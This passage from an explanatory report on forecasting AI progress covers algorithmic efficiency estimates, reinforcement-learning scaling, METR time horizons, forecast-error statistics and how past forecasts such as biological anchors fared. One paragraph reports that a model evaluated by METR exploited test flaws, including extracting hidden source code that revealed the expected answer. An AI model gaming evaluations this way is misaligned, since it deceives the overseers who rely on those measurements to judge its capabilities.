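Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find where the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023 came from, they reversed the improvements of those years one at a time in small language models and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same loss.

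Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change of architecture in 2017, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Adding estimates from other research for changes these tests didn't cover, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. Before 2017 a typical language model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Its successor, the Transformer, processes a whole passage at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend holds up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the Transformer's advantage grows to 352 times. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size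 to DeepMind's adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they counted adds 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400 times. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

Ho and colleagues considered this possibility in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and judged it negligible, because their fits showed almost no change in the scaling exponents. The experiments test it more directly, but they are very small. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs could narrow the gap, and their total is still 6.5 times too small to explain the 22,000.

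If these findings are right, the rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. As developers train larger mixture-of-experts models, their efficiency therefore stays constant relative to an ordinary Transformer, but it grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM.

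A forecast that adds algorithms and compute as separate terms can be right while compute grows at its usual rate, but it goes wrong when compute growth slows. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year, and then compute growth drops to 2x. With separate terms, effective compute still grows 6x a year, or about 1,300-fold over four years. If all the efficiency gains came from larger scale, they would fall to 1.7x a year, and effective compute would grow only 144-fold over the same period. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also slows when compute growth does, but the reason is that researchers can run fewer experiments.

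The truth probably lies between these cases. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling research, much newer than the work on pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on it. They measured how often a model solved 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of its training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

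pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The best recipe had a B of about 2, which means that twice M gives 80% of the total gain and ten times M gives 99%. Another tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point of the total gain.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. But changes to the recipe can raise the ceiling. In one set of experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model beat the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that reaches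 the ceiling of one recipe can look for another or pretrain a bigger model, though pretraining a bigger model makes the forecast depend on training compute again.

A ceiling is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the observed training almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the levelling-off usually starts only at compute budgets that few researchers can afford. Extrapolating to as much as about twice the observed compute was reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. A forecast for 2030 has to extrapolate across many more doublings, and over that range the two formulas give completely different results.

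### The price of a fixed capability

Longer reasoning raises a different problem, because its cost recurs with every use. A developer can spread the cost of a larger training run over all its users, but if each answer takes ten times as much reasoning, every answer costs ten times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the recent gain in capability comes from longer reasoning, and he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

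The price of a given AI capability falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023: 5–10x a year, and an average of 13x a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. At 10x a year, a task that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two years. At that rate, capabilities that now require expensive reasoning will soon be cheap, although anyone who needs the best available model will keep paying a high price.

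Extending such rates to 2030 would be risky. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition and more efficient serving, and a seller can't cut its profit margin forever. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on open models that many firms can offer, of about 3x a year from algorithms after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Genewein and colleagues combine 3x for algorithms with 1.5x for hardware to get a conservative 4x a year. At that rate, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

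Forecasters also need to check which price they are using. Developers charge by the token, but a customer wants a finished task:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose the price per token falls by a factor of 10, while a new model uses 8 times as many tokens and succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. The cost per completed task only halves. If a person has to check every attempt, the employer must also pay that person's wages, which may not fall at all. A tenfold fall in token prices can therefore leave an employer with little reason to change anything.

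Counts of compute may understate what developers can serve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6x. Serving a model depends on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All these trends come from years when people did most of the research, so they could understate future progress if AI systems take over more of that work.

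Developers report that AI has large effects on their own work. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that its staff estimated AI made them about four times as productive. The company also says that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

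This does not mean that research itself is four or eight times faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4–2x. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But the trend is clearly upward. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

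Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, but each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their condition is a product of three terms:

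return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume both triple each year, so this term equals 1. For the third term, they use Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI, and assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

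Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain. They consider even fourfold very likely an overestimate, but they think the figure is rising.

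The conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. With a twofold gain in productivity, the top of METR's range, the figure is about 4%, below both thresholds. Algorithmic gains that depend on scale make an acceleration less likely, because they need larger training runs to have their full effect. Ho considered both points and came to think a runaway acceleration less likely than before, though still possible.

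Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration might fade. If training has two equally costly parts and AI makes one of them free, efficiency only doubles, and further gains depend on the other part. AI may also improve fastest at work that a computer can check, so research on algorithms could speed up without much effect on the rest of the economy.

The overall pace of progress has not shown a sustained doubling so far. The best ECI score has kept rising at about 14 points a year since September 2024, and double that pace would be about 28. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. They answered almost a year before OpenAI reported its 100-fold increase.

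## How uncertainty grows when a trend is extended to 2030

A forecaster who extends a trend from early 2026 to 2030 faces four years of surprises and may also have measured the trend wrongly. AI's history is too short to show how large the resulting errors usually are. Older technologies are a better guide, because researchers can make a forecast using only the data available in some past year and compare it with what happened.

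### Forecasts of other technologies

Researchers have mostly tested two simple rules. Under Moore's law in its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two can be compatible.

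Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested these rules and several rivals on past data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year, so the logarithmic error itself grew faster in longer forecasts.

An AI forecast based on compute resembles Wright's law, because it ties progress to inputs, while one based on dates resembles Moore's law. If production grows exponentially, both laws produce the same curve, and past data can't show which is right. Compute-based and date-based forecasts are likewise indistinguishable as long as compute grows at a steady rate, and they will diverge only if that growth slows.

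Until then, agreement between the two rules is weak confirmation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be when a trend is extended. From cost records for 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly, including transistors, solar panels and beer. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, so their results apply to technologies with an established record of improvement.

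They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a technology that has a bad year continues from its new, higher cost and doesn't return to the old trend line. The variance of the forecast error, also on a logarithmic scale, is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The K²τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The K²τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from limited data, since any error in the estimated drift is repeated in every year of the forecast. If the forecast covers more years than the data used to estimate the drift, the second term is larger.

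Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula gives, apparently because shocks are correlated, so an unusually good year tends to follow another. The formula matches the errors if 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. For a long forecast based on a long history, this correction multiplies the variance by about 1.9 and the standard deviation by about 1.4.

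Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels, and the standard deviation of those changes, K, was 0.15 on a log scale. The trend implied that the price would fall by more than 80% between 2013 and 2030, but they still estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### A four-year forecast from one year of data

The formula also works with quarters, as long as K, τ and m all refer to quarters. METR's estimates give the following record time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) at the end of each quarter-long step:

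| Date | Record holder | Time horizon | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | |
| May 2025 | o3 | 121 minutes | 0.70 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 0.57 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 0.40 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 0.81 |

The natural log of the horizon rose by an average of 0.62 a quarter, so the horizon grew 1.86x a quarter. Sixteen more quarters at that rate would bring it to about 250,000 hours in February 2030, or roughly 120 working years of 2,000 hours each.

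K is 0.176, m is 4 and τ is 16. The term in brackets is 16 + 256/4, or 80, and four-fifths of it comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. The standard deviation is 0.176 × √80, or 1.57, so one standard deviation is a factor of 4.8 in either direction. Four changes are too few to estimate K precisely, so a 95% interval must extend about 3.2 standard deviations each way instead of the usual two. It runs from 1,700 hours to 37 million hours, or from less than one working year to more than 18,000. Correlated shocks would widen it further.

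Even this interval may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. At METR's slowest published growth rate, that relation gives a K of about 1 a year, compared with only 0.35 from the four quarters above. The relation may not hold for AI, which would be improving faster than any technology in their data, but four steady quarters could easily be luck.

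### Three growth rates for one trend

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the horizon, which differ only in how far back the data go (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, 1,426 days before 1 January 2030, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every d days from then on, it would be about 12 × 2^(1,426/d) hours at the start of 2030.

| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon in January 2030 | Working years |
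|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 7.3 | 1,800 hours | 0.9 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 10.9 | 23,000 hours | 11 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 16.1 | 840,000 hours | 420 |

The highest result is about 460 times the lowest, although all three use the same measure and starting point. METR's 95% interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives results between 5,600 and 123,000 hours, a factor of 22. So the choice of fitting window changes the result far more than the statistical error in the middle doubling time does. METR gave no interval for the fastest rate.

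These rates predate METR's correction of March 2026, while the 12-hour starting point already includes it. The error had made growth look too fast by raising the horizons of strong models and lowering those of weak ones, but newer models have since offset the correction's effect. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. With these doubling times, the forecasts become 2,300 and 26,000 hours.

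Changing the test tasks had a larger effect. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The shorter doubling time alone raises the forecast for 2030 from 4,700 hours to 23,000.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they reported, as one would expect if growth rates rarely change permanently. This supports using the longest history, so a forecaster should start from the slowest rate and depart from it only for a good reason.

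There is a fairly good reason to consider the faster rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, so the idea predates the 2026 results. The Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up around April 2024. But part of that acceleration came from reinforcement learning, whose share of training compute can't keep multiplying. A doubling time of about four months, close to METR's middle rate, is easier to defend than either extreme, but choosing it still means guessing which part of the past the next four years will resemble.

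Forecasters sometimes choose a value between what the long-run trend implies and what faster recent growth implies. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the long-run trend had pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but that her January forecast used a median of 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. A compromise of that size is reasonable over one year, when the two growth rates have had little time to diverge, but over four years they diverge too far for any middle value to be as reasonable.

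### How much the starting point can move

The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain, and Cotra gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the growth rate is right, a forecast for 2030 will be off by the same factor as the starting point, so this adds a 12-fold range to each of the three forecasts.

In March, METR (2026) tested how reasonable changes in method affect its estimates. It began with a mistake it had just corrected, which was that its software penalized steep curves and so made every fitted curve of success rate against task length slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so the mistake had raised some horizons substantially.

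Other changes also tended to lower the result:

| Change in method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different shapes of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has not made public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | Roughly 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

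Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Task lengths are uncertain because METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of about four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR stressed that its adjustment for this is very rough, and could not rule out a reduction in those horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

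With both the private tasks and the adjustment for task lengths, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. That is still within the published interval, and METR thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these choices of method.

A lower figure for the newest model also lowers the estimated growth rate, which in a random walk with drift depends only on the first and last observations. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 97 days if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, but every 143 days if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. Both calculations can use about the same starting value, because adjusting for task lengths made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Extended to January 2030, the first trend gives a horizon of about 330,000 hours and the second about 5,300.

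### Breaks in the trend

A statistical interval covers surprises of the kind already in the data. It doesn't cover a change in whatever produces the trend.

Processor clock speeds are a good example. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, so speeds had grown about 42% a year. Ten more years at that rate would have brought them above 120 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chip of 2014 reached 4.4 gigahertz.

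The cause was heat. As transistors shrank, engineers had lowered the voltage, which kept the power used per square millimetre of chip roughly constant. By about 2005 they could not lower it much further without too much current leaking through switched-off transistors. Higher speeds then produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove.

Transistor counts kept growing throughout, from 125 million in the Pentium 4 of 2004 to 2.6 billion in a high-end desktop chip of 2014. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only programs that can divide up their work. Someone who followed transistor counts alone would have missed that one of the main benefits of adding transistors had stopped.

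The error formula would have made a miss this large look very unlikely. With 11 years of history and the K of 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistor costs, one standard deviation after ten years is a factor of 2.9. The forecast speed was about 28 times the actual speed, an error of more than three standard deviations.

Several AI trends are nested in this way. Compute could keep growing at the expected rate while each tenfold increase no longer lengthens the tasks AI can complete, and a forecaster who monitored only chip sales or data centres would not notice. Capability can also improve without more training compute, as when GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 while using less.

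Farmer and Lafond's data contain several breaks, which they judged neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Their correction for correlated shocks therefore includes the effect of ordinary breaks, averaged over many technologies. But a forecast for a single technology can still be far off if its trend breaks, as the trend in clock speeds did.

A trend can also accelerate, and this may have happened at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that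 share very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could show a single jump with no change in the underlying rate. METR also warned that growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow, so the result may again depend on the choice of fitting window.

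If a doubled rate lasted and applied to time horizons, it would square the growth factor forecast for 2030. At METR's middle rate, the horizon grows about 1,900-fold by January 2030, but at twice that rate it would grow 3.7 million-fold.

### When the measure stops working

Every forecast above also assumes that someone will still be able to measure the horizon in 2030. But in a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even its expanded task suite as nearly saturated.

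Cheating also complicated measurement in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on which attempts METR counted as cheating. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

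METR released a new version of its task suite in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to research, but a trend that combines results from the old and new suites partly reflects the change in tasks.

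A measure can also keep rising while becoming a worse guide to what people want to know. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A model with METR's 12-hour horizon would complete more than half of the tasks in each group.

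Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four percentages, with each task placed at the middle of its range, gives a rough horizon for real research work. The horizon at 50% success rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the horizon at 80% rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are far too few for a reliable curve, especially at 80%, but the result fits an argument by the writer Ramez Naam. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that at 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend predict.

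METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a curve that levels off: growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings. These are sound reasons for leaving a ceiling out of the fit, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling.

### Trends chosen because they are steep

People rarely pick a trend to extend at random. They notice the measures that have grown fastest, and some of that growth is luck.

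Suppose ten measures of AI all improve at the same true rate and each have the K of 0.176 a quarter calculated above, and a forecaster extends whichever has grown fastest over the past four quarters. The standard error of each measured rate is K/√m, which is 0.088 when m is 4. If the ten measures are independent, the largest measured rate will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Over 16 quarters, this adds 2.2 to the natural logarithm of the forecast, so the forecast will typically be about nine times too high. An interval calculated for that measure alone would not show this bias, because the calculation ignores that the measure was chosen for growing fastest.

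Choosing the steepest of METR's three fitting windows has a similar effect, though there are only three windows and they overlap. A forecaster can avoid the bias by choosing the measure and the window before seeing the next results. A forecaster who hasn't done so can still publish the forecast for every window, as in the table of three rates, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

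## How earlier forecasts of AI capability turned out

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have used computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Forecasts of benchmark scores began later but are easier to grade, because many included a deadline and a probability.

### Matching the speed of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that a computer would need to perform about 10^13 calculations per second to match a human brain. He started with the retina, because researchers understood its work well enough to program something similar, and scaled up to the size of the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

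The supercomputer arrived earlier than forecast, in 2003, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that ran at 10^13 FLOP per second and cost about $5 million. But nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil gave a higher estimate of the brain's speed, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (10^14 connections, each making 200 calculations per second). He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019. A graphics card that sold for about $1,000 that year managed about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second in ordinary arithmetic, which was too slow by a factor of about 1,500. In low-precision arithmetic, it was too slow by a factor of about 200. Kurzweil also expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human.

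The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early, but the AI he expected with it did not. The hardware Kurzweil forecast is late, and his date for the AI has not yet passed. Both men estimated the speed needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to produce one, which is the larger computing requirement for today's models.

### How biological anchors work

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed that gap in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. To answer this, she estimated how much training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020, and when that much would become affordable.

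For the first half, her main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person takes in in one second. Cotra estimated that the brain uses about 10^15 FLOP per second and the model would use 10^16, to allow for less efficient design. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 if the model resembles existing networks. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters, with K and α taken from research on scaling. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped.

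Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore split this approach into three anchors, and added three others that rest on different analogies with biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises her estimates:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a person growing up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
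| Short horizon | H is 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. They differ by 13 orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment.

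For the second half, Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that spending would then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. On these assumptions, a developer could afford the compute required under the medium-horizon anchor by about 2044. Combining all the anchors gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

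In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She also raised her estimate of the compute a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, for three reasons. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and training runs used about half of a chip's peak speed instead of the third she had assumed.

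### What can be graded now

Cotra's 2020 inputs imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, based on spending of $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast was close for one made five years ahead, but probably because she underestimated compute per dollar and overestimated spending, and the two errors cancelled out. If the later figure for compute per dollar is right, $1 billion would have bought almost ten times as much compute as she first assumed, so the run must have cost much less than $1 billion.

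Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 blog post, compares her assumption of about 1.3x a year with Epoch AI's estimate of 3x. Together with smaller errors in the other inputs, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, when it grew 10.7x. The error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of that gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

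Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a model that doesn't exist yet. Even the unadjusted figure, 1.7x a year, would have been too low. If the same calculation starts from Grok 4 and uses the measured rates, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030 instead of 2044. So one badly chosen number moved the date by more than a decade. However, the measured rate for algorithms is disputed and may depend on continued growth in compute.

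The anchors themselves are harder to grade. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is more than the lifetime anchor's median. Grok 4 did not transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so that median now looks too low. The horizon length, H, is how long a model takes to get useful feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the task. In Cotra's own example, a model that handles customer calls lasting several minutes might learn mostly from one word at a time. Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizons ruled out because models already complete tasks that take people hours, but long tasks don't necessarily require long horizons.

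Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set early and late limits on when AI will arrive. The late limit has held up well, since few forecasters now expect AI to take longer than Cotra did. The early limit is more doubtful. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges. That made its uncertainty too small, and its 8% chance by 2030 may prove too low.

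### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest on four AI benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The first results were:

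| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the paper introducing the benchmark had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but models reached that level three years early.

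The 2022 forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But the contest would still have underestimated progress by 2023, when its forecast was 21% and the actual score was 69.6%.

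Low effort and poor tools may explain some of the error. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. But Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety group, which has a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group saw only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, even by 2026.

The older benchmark LAMBADA would have been a better guide for forecasters. The best score on this test of predicting the last word of a passage had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Scores on a benchmark that few people have worked on can rise very quickly once someone tries, so forecasters should have given a wide interval when the first score was low.

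In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed MMLU again. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, while their median forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models' strengths would already give 74.2%.

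Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. MATH scores rose by about 18 points. He estimated that a larger and better-trained model should have added 6 of those points, and that much of the rest came from teaching the model to write out its solutions step by step. A forecast based on compute alone would therefore have missed much of the gain. Steinhardt had named most of the sources of improvement in advance but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

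### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 FRI could grade 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

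| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
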